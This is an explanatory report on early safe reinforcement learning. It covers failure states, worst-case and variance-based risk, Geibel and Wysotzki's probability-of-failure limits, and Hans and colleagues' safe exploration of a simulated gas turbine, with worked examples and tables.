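# Failure states in early safe reinforcement learning and what they left out

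## What early safe reinforcement learning meant by risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller, usually called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it learns which actions lead to higher rewards. Safe reinforcement learning developed in the 1990s and 2000s, when researchers wanted to use the method on robots, turbines and industrial processes, where a bad action can break something or hurt someone. Many of them described danger by marking certain states of the controlled system as bad before learning began. They used "error state", "fatal state" and "failure state" to mean much the same thing. This report uses "failure state" for all three.

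### A chemical plant and its controller

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure passes some threshold. The plant's state is what the controller measures at a given moment, such as temperature, pressure and the level in a tank. An action is a change to a valve or a heater. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the reward is the yield of the past hour. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the plant reached that state, the control problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. The next state may also depend on chance, so the same valve setting at the same temperature can lead to different pressures an hour later.

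A controller that chased only the next hour's yield would plan badly, so the usual objective is the return, the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a steady yield of 10 units an hour has a return of 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. One policy can produce many different returns by chance, so standard methods look for the policy with the highest average, called the expected return. The best-known of these methods, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it adds the reward received to the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and moves the estimate part of the way towards that sum. The temporal difference is the sum minus the old estimate, so it is positive when the step turned out better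 than expected and negative when it turned out worse.

An absorbing state is one that the process never leaves, and every reward after that is zero. A finished batch and an exploded plant are both absorbing states.

Under that convention, a policy that is certain to blow up the plant eventually can have a higher expected return than a cautious one. Suppose that cautious running yields 10 units an hour, while hotter running yields 12 but carries a 1% chance each hour that the plant explodes. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is 100 for the cautious policy and 12 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 110, for the hot one. The hot policy's return is higher because the only loss from an explosion in this model is the yield that would have followed it. A designer can add a penalty at the moment of explosion, and with these numbers any penalty above 110 units reverses the choice. But someone then has to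 express the harm of an explosion in units of yield, which Geibel and Wysotzki thought inappropriate where human lives were at stake.

### Why trial and error alarmed engineers

The discussion so far concerns the controller's final policy, but engineers had a more immediate worry about what the controller would do while learning. A learning controller has to try an action to find out whether it is good, and trying actions to gain information is called exploration. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, takes the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Boltzmann exploration also chooses at random but gives actions with higher estimates better odds. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008), a paper from Siemens about controlling gas turbines, stated that none of these methods is safe, since the random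 component always leaves some chance of a damaging step.

A crash hardly matters in simulation, because the program restarts and the next episode begins. In *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at McGill University, Law (2005) observed that this kind of learning takes place over many lives of the agent, and that outside the simulator "reincarnation is rarely an option".

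In a 1993 experiment, described in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, Singh, Barto and colleagues simulated a mobile robot that had to cross two rooms joined by a corridor as fast as possible without touching the walls. The first version of the robot learned with raw accelerations as its actions. It hit the walls more than 200 times and took more than 20,000 trials to reach a level of performance that the second version reached in 100. The second version learned only how to blend two ready-made steering rules, one that pushed the robot straight away from obstacles and one that ran it alongside them. For a robot with no limit on its acceleration, Singh and colleagues gave conditions under which every such blend reaches the goal without a collision. With a limit, blending only lowered the risk. The first version's final solution was 6% better than the second's.

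The researchers, however, derived the steering rules by solving an equation over a map of the obstacles and the goal. Because the designers already knew where the walls were, the robot did not have to discover them by hitting them. García and Fernández (2015) later made the general point in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a controller exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable, so avoiding such states completely requires some outside knowledge.

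Singh and colleagues also noted in passing that researchers often modelled catastrophic results as reaching a "failure" state, so the label was already common by 1993. It was not yet a theory of risk, and the first such theories in reinforcement learning took a different approach.

### The worst possible return

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, started from a complaint about averages. Decision theorists had long known that the expected value can be a treacherous guide, he wrote, and most reinforcement learning researchers had not concerned themselves with the matter. His alternative was the minimax criterion: judge each policy by the worst return that it could possibly produce, and choose the policy whose worst return is highest. (Heger wrote in terms of costs, so that his controller minimises the largest possible cost. The two versions are equivalent.)

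His example, as García and Fernández reproduce it in terms of rewards, has three states and two policies, π and µ.

| Policy | Expected return | Worst possible return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
| µ | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

Policy π has the higher expected return, but µ has the higher worst-case return. The term 2γ appears in every cell and cancels, so the discount factor doesn't affect this disagreement. Policy π returns one more unit on average, but it can return 266 units less, and most people would probably choose µ. However, the example doesn't designate any state as a disaster, and a return of 44 is bad only because it is low. Heger's criterion accounts for danger exactly to the extent that the rewards already reflect it.

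He also supplied a learning algorithm, Q̂-learning. In the reward version its update is

Q̂(s, a) ← min[ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Ordinary Q-learning blends good and bad experiences together. Here the estimate can only fall, so a single bad experience settles the matter and no number of good ones will raise the value again.

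The worst-case criterion is very pessimistic, and this can lead to very bad behavior. Law recounts a test that Chris Gaskett published in 2003, in which an agent had to walk near a cliff and its moves sometimes went astray. The agent learned to jump off the cliff from its starting square. This is sensible under the worst-case criterion, because any fall that is possible on the way counts as certain, and falling at once scores better than walking a few steps and then falling. Heger himself proposed a softer variant that excludes bad outcomes whose probability is below a chosen level α. This avoids the extreme cases, but the designer has to decide how rare a catastrophe must be before the controller may disregard it.

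### Return that varies

A second notion of risk came from economics and control theory, where a policy is risky if its return R varies widely. In the textbook form, the controller maximises E(R) − k·Var(R), and a more cautious designer chooses a larger k. A related objective, which goes back to Howard and Matheson (1972), is (1/β)·log E(e^βR). For small β this is roughly E(R) + (β/2)·Var(R), so maximising it penalises variability when β is negative and rewards it when β is positive.

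Variance treats an unexpected gain as just as risky as a loss of the same size, and it can understate the risk of a severe but very rare disaster. The exponential form generally requires policies that change over time, and it fits poorly with methods like Q-learning that work without a model of the process.

Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), also at Siemens, avoided this in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* by leaving the return unchanged and changing how the controller learns from prediction errors. Their method multiplies each positive temporal difference by 1 − κ and each negative one by 1 + κ, where κ is a number between −1 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a step that turned out 10 units better than expected counts as 5, and a step that turned out 10 units worse counts as 15. At κ = 0 the method is ordinary Q-learning. As κ approaches 1, the learned policy approaches Heger's worst-case optimum,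 while negative values make it risk-seeking. They proved that the modified equations have exactly one solution for every κ strictly between −1 and 1.

Neuneier and Mihatsch tested their method on an artificial stock whose price moved between 1 and 2, drifting upwards, with a sudden drop becoming more likely the higher it went. At each step the investor held either cash or stock and paid a fee for switching from cash into stock. As κ increased, the learned policy bought stock in steadily fewer cases. At κ = 0.9 it bought in only 5, and the worst-case policy never bought, because the price could always fall. Intermediate values of κ gave more useful results. In 10,000 simulated runs each for κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4, starting from a state in which a drop was very likely, the higher settings produced fewer losses with no significant change in the gains. This is an advantage over a variance penalty,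 which would have reduced both.

κ sets an attitude toward risk, but it has no meaning that an engineer could put in a specification, because nobody can tell from κ = 0.4 how often the plant will explode. Geibel and Wysotzki noted that the parameter's effect on the value function has no explicit expression.

### Limits on a second quantity, and states marked as bad

Engineers tend to write requirements as limits, and there was a form of MDP to match. In a constrained MDP the controller maximises expected return while one or more other expected quantities stay within bounds:

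maximise E(R) over policies π, subject to hᵢ(π) ≤ αᵢ for each constraint i

For the plant, h₁ might be the expected quantity of solvent released in a year and α₁ the permitted amount. The constraints define an allowable subset of policies, and the controller looks for the best policy in it. If the limits are too tight, the subset is empty. Because h₁ is an average, a plant that meets the limit can still release far more than α₁ in a particular year.

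The form lets the designer choose what counts as risk: h can be based on the variance of the return, a floor under the expected return, or the probability of entering a labelled failure state, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's work on error states. In 2005 they presented this as an alternative view, because most risk-sensitive work dealt with the variance of the return or its worst outcomes. Law's review of the same year lists four approaches: reweighted surprises, variance, pessimism and the probability of a fatal event. Law then adds another, which scores an action as risky if its outcome is hard to predict or its expected immediate reward is low.

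There was good reason to define risk by failure states rather than by the variance or worst case of the return. In a small grid world, Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy heading for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance in its return than one heading for the goal as fast as possible. Every policy in that world also had the same worst-case return, so the first policy was no riskier than the second by either measure.

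Hans and colleagues made the related objection that, without chance, the earlier methods reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning. This is right for criteria based on the return. A policy with only one possible return has no variance, and its worst case is its average. If the most productive policy damages the plant every time and the reward does not reflect the damage, these criteria do not penalize it. Hans and colleagues made the same objection to Geibel's earlier work on error states, where it seems weaker. Without chance, the probability of reaching an error state is either 0 or 1, so any limit below 1 still excludes the policies that reach one.

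Defining risk by failure states has a drawback that return-based methods do not share in the same form, because someone must specify those states beforehand. In *Learning to avoid risky actions*, Malfaz and Salichs (2011) built an agent that records the worst result of each action. They contrasted it with Geibel's approach, in which risk means entering one of a set of predefined fatal states, and pointed out that their agent had no such information about its states. Their agent still relied on human foresight, because it had a reward function written by its designers and a threshold below which a bad result began to count. But this reliance is much more obvious with a list of failure states. If the list omits explosions, the controller's measured risk can be zero even when the plant explodes.

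Some dangers may be impossible to express in this mathematics, others can be expressed once someone specifies them, and still others may be missing because researchers did not ask about them. Telling these apart requires examining what the designer had to know in advance for each definition of risk to work.

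## Failure states as a probability to be kept below a limit

To use Peter Geibel's definition of risk, a designer must list the states that count as failure and set the highest acceptable probability of reaching one. Geibel introduced the idea in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001), for finite MDPs with what he called fatal states. In 2005 he and Fritz Wysotzki developed it more fully, with a proof, an algorithm and two experiments. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, cite the 2005 paper as the early example of a constraint on the probability of failure.

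### From a list of states to a probability

Geibel and Wysotzki mark off a set Φ of failure states within the set of all states. Reaching any of them ends the run. A second set, Γ, contains the harmless endings, such as a finished batch, and no state belongs to both. The risk of a state x under a given policy is the probability that a run starting in x ever enters Φ:

ρ(x) = P(xᵢ ∈ Φ for some i | x₀ = x)

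The probability of reaching a failure state from x is 1 if x is itself a failure state and 0 if x is a harmless end state. For any other state, it depends on the policy.

Q-learning estimates expected sums of rewards, so it can't estimate this probability directly. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore rewrote the probability as an expected sum. They added an artificial state, η, which the process enters after any state in Φ or Γ and never leaves. They also gave the agent a second signal, r̄, alongside the reward. This signal is 1 on the step from a failure state to η and 0 on every other step.

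A run that fails reaches one failure state and leaves it once, so its costs add up to 1. In any other run they add up to 0. If q is the probability of failing, the expected total cost is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, which is the risk. A run incurs the cost when it leaves the failure state, not when it enters, because a run that starts in Φ never enters it but must still have a total cost of 1 under the definition.

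The expected total cost equals the probability of failure only if failure states are absorbing, which guarantees that no run incurs the cost twice. The costs must also be undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure after 20 steps would add only 0.12 to the total instead of 1, so the sum would understate the probability.

Leaving out the discount is a problem when a process has no natural end. The hotter policy for the chemical plant carried a 1% chance of an explosion each hour. If the plant runs forever, an explosion is certain, so the risk is 1 and any limit below 1 excludes the policy. But a policy with a one-in-a-million chance each hour also has a risk of 1, so a designer can't use this measure to tell the two apart unless the run has a fixed length.

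Discounting the costs at 0.9 gives about 0.083 for the first policy and 0.000009 for the second. These numbers distinguish the policies, but neither is the probability of an explosion over the plant's life. Geibel and Wysotzki pointed out that if the controller's job has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step for some unrelated reason, the discounted risk is the probability of failing before it ends. They thought this measure might suit long or continuing tasks, where failures in the near future matter more.

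### A limit instead of a price

The designer's second input is the limit ω, a number between 0 and 1. The problem is then

maximise the average of V(x) over the starting states, subject to ρ(x) ≤ ω for each of them

where V(x) is the expected return from x. This is a constrained MDP in which the bounded quantity is the probability of failure. The controller does not have to make failure as unlikely as possible, only to stay within the limit.

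Consider a robot that can take two routes to a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9.

| Route | Steps | Chance of failure per step | Risk | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Slow | 2 | 0.02 | 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396 | 0.9 × 0.98² ≈ 0.864 |

Fast has the higher value, but with ω = 0.05 only Slow is allowed.

The obvious alternative to a limit is a penalty for failing. With a penalty of 1, Slow scores about 0.83 and Fast 0.80, so the robot still takes the slow route. If the reward for reaching the goal is tripled and the penalty stays the same, Fast scores 2.60 and Slow 2.56, so the robot takes the route that fails more often. Under any fixed penalty, a large enough reward will make the robot choose Fast, whereas the limit of 0.05 excludes Fast whatever the goal is worth. I think this is the strongest reason for keeping risk separate from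 reward, and it shows the practical importance of Geibel and Wysotzki's objection to measuring a deadly explosion in units of yield. They also argued that a designer who sets a penalty does not know what probability of failure will result.

Researchers in automated planning later faced the same choice. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld distinguish failures with a finite penalty from failures with an infinite one. Someone who misses a concert loses the price of the ticket, so it can be rational to book a cheap flight with a risky connection. For a climber on Everest, they treat the penalty for dying as infinite. Every route carries some chance of death, so every route has an infinite expected cost, and expected cost can't be used to choose between them. They instead find the policies with the lowest chance of death, then pick the one with the lowest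 cost among those. They also showed that a large enough finite penalty leads to the same policies.

The robot would always take Slow under the Everest rule. Geibel and Wysotzki's rule is more permissive, and the robot takes Fast if the designer sets ω at 0.15. That seems right for most engineering, where some risk is unavoidable and the last small reduction may be very expensive, but someone has to justify the value of ω.

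### How the controller learns within the limit

The algorithm combines value and risk into a single score,

ξV(x) − ρ(x)

where the weight ξ (the Greek letter xi) is zero or more. The agent keeps two estimates for each action u in each state x: Q for the return and Q̄ for the risk. After a step to a new state x′ it updates both:

Q(x, u) ← (1 − α) Q(x, u) + α [r + γQ(x′, u\*)]

Q̄(x, u) ← (1 − α) Q̄(x, u) + α [r̄ + Q̄(x′, u\*)]

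Here α is the size of the correction, and u\* is the action in x′ with the highest combined score ξQ − Q̄. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that the second estimate becomes accurate only if the agent fails repeatedly. The limit therefore applies to the finished policy, not to the learning process.

Learning starts with ξ = 0, so only risk counts, and the agent finds the safest policy it can. If that policy exceeds the limit ω, the requirement is probably unachievable. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ slightly and the agent learns again, repeating until the risk in one of the relevant states exceeds ω. The algorithm then returns the last policy that stayed within the limit.

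The combined scores are 0.9ξ − 0.1 for the Fast route and 0.864ξ − 0.0396 for the Slow route. Slow scores higher until ξ passes about 1.69. At that point the agent would switch to Fast, raising its risk to 0.1, so the algorithm stops and keeps Slow.

Dividing the combined score by ξ gives V − ρ/ξ, in which each failure subtracts 1/ξ units of reward. Geibel and Wysotzki pointed out that if both criteria use the same discount factor, their method has the same optimal policies as ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of 1/ξ for failing. The method therefore still trades the explosion off against reward, but the designer specifies a probability of failure and the algorithm searches for a penalty that achieves it. In the example, Slow scores higher whenever the penalty exceeds 1/1.69, or about 0.59, times the reward for reaching the goal. If that reward triples, so does the threshold.

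Many current methods also adjust a weight, but they apply it to the cost. They subtract a multiple λ of the cost from the reward, raising λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the penalty for violating the constraint.

A search over weights can miss good policies. Suppose there is a third route, sometimes one step long and sometimes two, with a risk of 0.049 and a value of 0.868. It is within the limit and better than Slow, but it is not the top-scoring route at any value of ξ. It scores higher than Slow only when ξ exceeds about 2.6, and by then Fast scores higher than both. Geibel and Wysotzki called their method a heuristic and said that its solutions would generally be suboptimal. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out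 more generally that using a fixed weight does not necessarily solve the constrained problem.

A policy that chooses at random could also do better. With only the original two routes, taking Fast in 17% of runs would bring the overall risk to exactly 0.05 and raise the value from 0.864 to 0.870. Geibel and Wysotzki knew that the best policies for such problems are generally randomised, but they considered only deterministic ones for efficiency and to keep the controller predictable.

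Learning may also never settle. Geibel and Wysotzki expected oscillations when the value is discounted and the risk is not, and they saw some in preliminary experiments. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) demonstrated a simple cause in a corridor of four states (failure, first, second and goal). Each step carries a penalty of 1, so the agent is penalized less if the run ends soon, at either end. In the first state it can try to go left or right. In the second it has no choice, and usually falls back to the first.

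Suppose the agent slips the wrong way 20% of the time, reaches the goal from the second state 20% of the time, and has a risk limit of 0.9. If its policy is to go right, stepping left once and then following that policy has a risk of 0.889. This is allowed and ends the run sooner, so the agent switches to going left. But always going left has a risk of 0.952, which breaks the limit, so it switches back. The agent switches because its estimate for each action assumes that it will follow its current policy afterwards, when it is about to change that policy.

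Geibel and Wysotzki prevented the oscillation for a fixed ξ by learning with the discounted risk, and they used the true risk only to decide when to stop raising ξ.

### The grid and the tank

Their first experiment used a 6×6 grid. The 11 squares along the left and bottom edges were failure states. One goal was right beside them, near the bottom-left corner, and the other was in the opposite corner. The agent moved up, down, left or right, and with probability 0.21 it went in one of the three directions it had not chosen. It received 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9 and ω = 0.13.

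The policy with the lowest risk had a mean value of 0.442 over all starting squares. The policy with the highest value reached 0.46, but its risk exceeded 0.13 from two squares. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy that kept the risk within the limit for all 25 ordinary squares. The two extreme values differ by only about 4%, so the grid shows that the method works as designed but is a weak test of how it handles hard trade-offs. With equal discount factors, a weight of 0.64 would correspond to a penalty of about 1.56 goal rewards per failure.

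Even the highest-value policy generally avoided the failure squares. Entering one carried no penalty, but it ended the run, so the agent could earn nothing more. This incentive to avoid endings also matters when a person wants to stop an agent. The lowest-risk policy headed for the goals even though reward played no part in it, because reaching a goal was the only way to rule out failure.

The second experiment came from chemical engineering. A tank receives two streams of liquid whose flow varies at random. It feeds a distillation column that works best with a steady inflow of 0.8 units. The controller sets the tank's outflow at each of 16 time steps, choosing from 21 values between 0.55 and 1.05. Its reward is minus the squared difference between the outflow and 0.8. The tank's level starts at 0.4, and a failure occurs if it leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75.

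In this problem the reward carries no information about the danger. A controller that always chooses 0.8 gets a perfect return of 0, whatever happens to the level. With average inflows, that policy raises the level from 0.4 to 0.74 in the first four steps, so even slightly more liquid than usual will take it over the maximum. Because the return never varies, risk measures based on the return can't detect this danger. Geibel and Wysotzki tried Neuneier and Mihatsch's risk-sensitive method on the tank and found that changing κ had no effect on what it learned.

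Li, Wendt and colleagues had solved a version of this problem in 2002 with conventional optimisation, assuming linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki compared two learned controllers with that solution. One used the tank's level at each step, while the other followed a fixed sequence of outflows. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, where lower is better. The results for the learned controllers are averages over 10 learning runs.

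| Controller | Within limits in at least 80% of runs | Within limits in at least 90% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, fixed sequence | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed sequence | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, sees the level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The learned controller that saw the level did best by a wide margin. But Li and colleagues' solution was a fixed sequence, so the fair comparison is with the learned fixed sequence (the first two rows), which did better at 80% and worse at 90%. The stronger argument for learning is that it needs only data from a real or simulated process, without equations for the tank or an assumption about the distribution of the inflows.

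Geibel and Wysotzki then added limits on the concentrations of the two substances in the tank, with inflow concentrations that were not normally distributed. The lowest risk the algorithm could find was 0.062, so it could not have met a risk limit of 0.05. They thought that giving the controller more measurements, or a record of past ones, would lower this minimum. The minimum risk therefore depended on what the controller could observe as well as on how dangerous the tank was.

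### What absorption leaves out

Suppose that the slow route leaks waste in 30% of runs. The risk of Slow is still 0.0396 because no leak state is in Φ, and its value is still 0.864 because the reward doesn't depend on leaks. With ω = 0.05, the algorithm still chooses Slow and correctly reports that it satisfies the limit.

The designer can represent a leak simply by adding the leak states to Φ. The risk of Slow is then at least 0.3, while the risk of Fast is still 0.1. Neither is within the limit, and Fast is now the policy with the lowest risk. If a leak means mopping the floor and a crash means that someone dies, the more complete list has made the method favour the more dangerous route. Every state in Φ counts as exactly 1, so the method cannot treat a crash as worse than a leak.

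A designer could list crashes and leaks separately and give each its own limit, say 0.05 for crashes and 0.4 for leaks. Constrained MDPs allow any number of limits, so they could also represent severity if the designer specified it. However, absorption still causes a problem, because if a leak ends the run, the model leaves out any crash that would have followed. If leaks happen at the very start of the slow route, the measured risk of a crash falls from 0.0396 to 0.7 × 0.0396, or about 0.028, although the real robot is no safer. To avoid this, the designer has to let the run continue after a leak and record the leak in the state.

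Absorption removes the aftermath of a failure. After the first failure, the only state left is η, where nothing happens. A controller that shuts the valves after an overflow therefore has the same risk and value as an otherwise identical one that keeps pumping. The agent also does not learn what to do after an overflow, because every training run stops there.

Geibel and Wysotzki wrote that later violations in the tank problem "do not make things worse" with respect to the chance constraint, meaning the required probability of staying within the limits throughout. This is correct, because the constraint concerns only whether a run ever leaves the permitted range. But they also set the value of every failure state to zero, the best return available in this problem, on the grounds that the controller could simply choose the ideal outflow from then on. Failure in the tank therefore relieved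 the controller of any further need to compromise, whereas failure in the grid ended the agent's chance of reaching a goal. In a real plant, the steps after an overflow might matter most.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an inequality that helps to show what is lost:

P(the run ever enters an unsafe state) ≤ E(number of steps spent in unsafe states)

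When unsafe states are absorbing and counted at most once per run, the count is either 0 or 1, so its expected value equals the probability of entering an unsafe state. Without absorption, the expected count can be much larger than the probability. For example, suppose two tank controllers each let the level go out of range in 10% of runs, but the first brings it back after one step and the second after eight. The probability is 0.1 for both, but the expected number of unsafe steps per run is 0.1 for the first and 0.8 for the second.

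Counting steps also has a weakness, because the average doesn't show how many runs were unsafe. A controller that leaves the range for one step in every run and one that leaves it for ten steps in a tenth of runs both average one unsafe step per run. Chen and colleagues object that a limit on the average can allow violations in every run. For self-driving cars, where one collision is too many, they prefer to limit the probability. A designer can guarantee a 10% limit on the probability by requiring an average of at most 0.1 unsafe steps per run, but that also excludes the second tank controller, which meets the probability limit. I don't think either measure is better in general. The probability suits harm that is complete the first time it happens, such as a death, while the count suits harm that accumulates, such as leaked waste.

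Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, each violation lowers the probability that the run counts as continuing, which gives a measure of survival. They prove that, even with only two states and two actions, this measure can stay the same while the expected total cost grows without limit. They regard a budget as the natural form of constraint for quantities such as fuel or total exposure.

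Some later researchers kept the idea of ending a run and softened it. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained a four-legged robot under more than 60 constraint terms, including limits on joint torque and on how hard the feet hit the ground. A violation does not stop the run. It reduces all the reward from that point on by a fraction that grows with the size of the violation:

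fraction = pₘₐₓ × (violation ÷ largest recent violation), capped at pₘₐₓ

For a torque limit with pₘₐₓ = 0.25, a violation half as large as the biggest recent one reduces future reward by 12.5%. The robot keeps moving and can earn more by correcting itself, so it learns to recover. In simulation on flat ground, the robot earned no reward when any violation ended all future reward. With graded reductions, it earned 683 on average and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time.

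This restores some information about how severe a failure is and what follows it, but only what the designers specify. Chane-Sane and colleagues set pₘₐₓ to 1 for knee and body collisions and for excessive foot forces, and to between 0.05 and 0.25 for all other constraints. If several constraints are broken at once, only the one with the largest fraction counts.

At the end of the 2005 paper, Geibel and Wysotzki already looked beyond a single limit on the first failure. They sketched a version in which each time step has its own condition and its own permitted probability of breaking it, so later violations still count after an early one. They expected the algorithm to be easy to change. In *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, Geibel (2006) considered a second running total alongside the return, with a limit either on its average or on the probability that it exceeds a threshold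 in a single run. If that total is litres of leaked waste, it includes the full size of a leak and everything that leaks afterwards.

The plain probability of failure is still used. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) include it in a method they tested on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they stress that limiting this probability is not equivalent to limiting expected total cost. Their constraint can apply to the expected value of any bounded function of the whole run, so it could depend on how bad a failure was and on what the robot did next. For the probability version, the designer still has to specify which states are safe.

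## Reward thresholds, backup controllers and explicit constraints

A designer who cannot list every failure state may still know how low the reward for a single step can fall before something breaks. Hans and colleagues required only this number, a safety threshold τ, and called a transition fatal if its reward is below τ. The threshold and the plant's behaviour together determine how dangerous each state is, including states where nothing has gone wrong yet.

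### States that are already lost

Their main definitions build on one another:

- An action is fatal in a state if it has any chance of causing a fatal transition there.
- A state is supercritical if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs.
- A state is critical if it is not supercritical, but at least one action there is fatal or might lead to a supercritical state.
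- All other states are safe.

A car travelling at 150 km/h, 20 metres from a wall, is undamaged, but no driver can stop it in time, so its state is supercritical. A little earlier, when hard braking would still have prevented the crash, its state was critical.

If every fatal transition counts as a failure in Geibel and Wysotzki's sense, a supercritical state is one whose risk is above zero under every policy. The classification has no degrees, so an action with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fatal transition is labelled fatal, just like one that is certain to cause it. Hans and colleagues require a safe policy to exist and exploration to start in a safe state. In a plant where every action carries some tiny chance of damage, all states are supercritical, so neither condition holds. This problem did not arise in Hans and colleagues' own test because their simulated turbine was deterministic.

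The simulation, called BurnSim, has two variables. The fuel supply f lies between 0 and 1, and the humming h is a vibration in the combustion chamber that can damage the turbine. At each step the controller lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05. If f′ is the new fuel level, the new humming h′ and the reward r are

h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)²

The first term of the reward represents power output, and the second penalizes humming. Humming grows when the fuel is above 0.5 and shrinks when it is below. The threshold τ is −1.

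Suppose the fuel is at 0.9 and the humming at 4. Keeping the fuel steady raises the humming to 7.2 and earns a reward of about +1.27, more than the turbine earns by running quietly at half fuel. On the next step, lowering the fuel gives about −2.94, keeping it steady −3.29 and raising it −3.67, and all three actions are fatal. The turbine could no longer be saved even before the first of these steps. Even if the controller had lowered the fuel at once, the humming would have reached 6.8, with a reward of +1.13, and every action after that would also have been fatal.

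A controller can get into this position by small steps that all look like improvements. If it starts with no fuel and raises the supply one step at a time, the reward increases every time. At a fuel level of 0.85 the humming is only 0.98. The formulas give these results for the next action, if the controller then lowers the fuel for as long as necessary:

| Next action | Immediate reward | Smallest reward from then on |
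| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the fuel | 2.48 | −0.23 |
| Keep it | 2.80 | −2.62 |
| Raise it | 3.14 | −10.82 |

Only lowering the fuel avoids a fatal transition, although it gives the smallest immediate reward. A patent on the same method, *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2013), describes the climb up to its final fuel level of 0.95. The humming there is 3.35 and the reward is about 3.2, the highest so far. Even if the controller starts cutting the fuel immediately, the humming rises to 59.14 and the reward drops to −138.45.

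### Judging an action before taking it

The right-hand column of the table shows the kind of information Hans and colleagues wanted from a safety function. For each state and action, the function estimates the smallest reward that will follow if the agent takes the action and then hands over to a backup policy, a cautious controller that returns the plant to familiar conditions. The agent doesn't take an action whose estimate is below τ.

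They admitted that such a function "can hardly be specified in advance". According to the patent, this is because specifying it would take detailed knowledge of the plant, which is generally not available. The agent therefore learns the function from experience. After each excursion, it records the smallest reward seen on the way back. To judge an untried action, it fits a quadratic surface to the nearest records (ten by default) and takes its estimate from that surface.

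This means predicting damage from data that contain none. It works in the turbine because the reward declines smoothly as the humming grows, so the records near the edge of the safe region show a downward trend. A seal that holds perfectly until it bursts would show no such trend, and a surface fitted to the earlier records would predict that normal running continues. Hans and colleagues said the method depends on the estimator extrapolating well enough, and they listed how to estimate its errors as an open question.

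The backup policy takes over whenever the agent reaches an unknown state. Existing plants often have a basic controller that can serve as the backup if it acts safely. For BurnSim, the researchers wrote a controller that raises the fuel when it is at or below 0.4 and lowers it otherwise. The fuel ends up alternating between 0.4 and 0.45, and every two steps reduce heavy humming by 28%.

Without such a controller, the agent has to learn a backup policy too. Ordinary reinforcement learning is unsuitable because the policy with the highest return may pass through a fatal transition on the way. Hans and colleagues therefore altered the Bellman equation, the rule that relates the value of an action to the value of what can follow it:

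Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ r, max over a′ of Q_min(s′, a′) ]

With the altered equation, the value of an action is the smallest single reward that can follow it, assuming the worst luck and the best later choices. Heger's worst-case criterion uses the total reward instead. Without discounting, it ranks the rewards 5, 5, −2, which total 8, above 0, 0, 0. The altered equation ranks 0, 0, 0 higher, which is right when any single reward below −1 means damage.

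According to the patent, the equation needs no discount factor, because there is no infinite sum to keep finite, but it has a useless solution in which every value is minus infinity. The calculation therefore starts with every value at plus infinity, and the observed rewards then lower them.

Finally, the agent explores in levels so that it approaches danger gradually. The starting state has level 0. A new state found by trying an action gets the next level up, while one found during a return under the backup policy keeps the level of the state before it. The agent tries every action that the safety function accepts at one level before it moves to the next. By the time it nears the edge of the safe region, it has many records from states just inside it.

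### What the turbine experiments found

Hans and colleagues ran two experiments, one with the ready-made backup controller and one with a backup policy that the agent learned from 324 steps demonstrated by a teacher. In the second, they set the value of any action the teacher had not tried to minus infinity so that the policy would never choose it. According to the patent, exploration lasted about 52,000 steps with the ready-made controller and 98,000 with the learned policy. Neither experiment produced a fatal transition.

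They then trained controllers on the collected data. The controllers' average rewards ranged from 1.132 to the optimum of 1.166. One of the two training methods, which uses a neural network to generalise between states, reached the optimum with the data from either experiment. The ready-made backup controller averages about 0.73 once the humming has died down, so exploration led to much better controllers.

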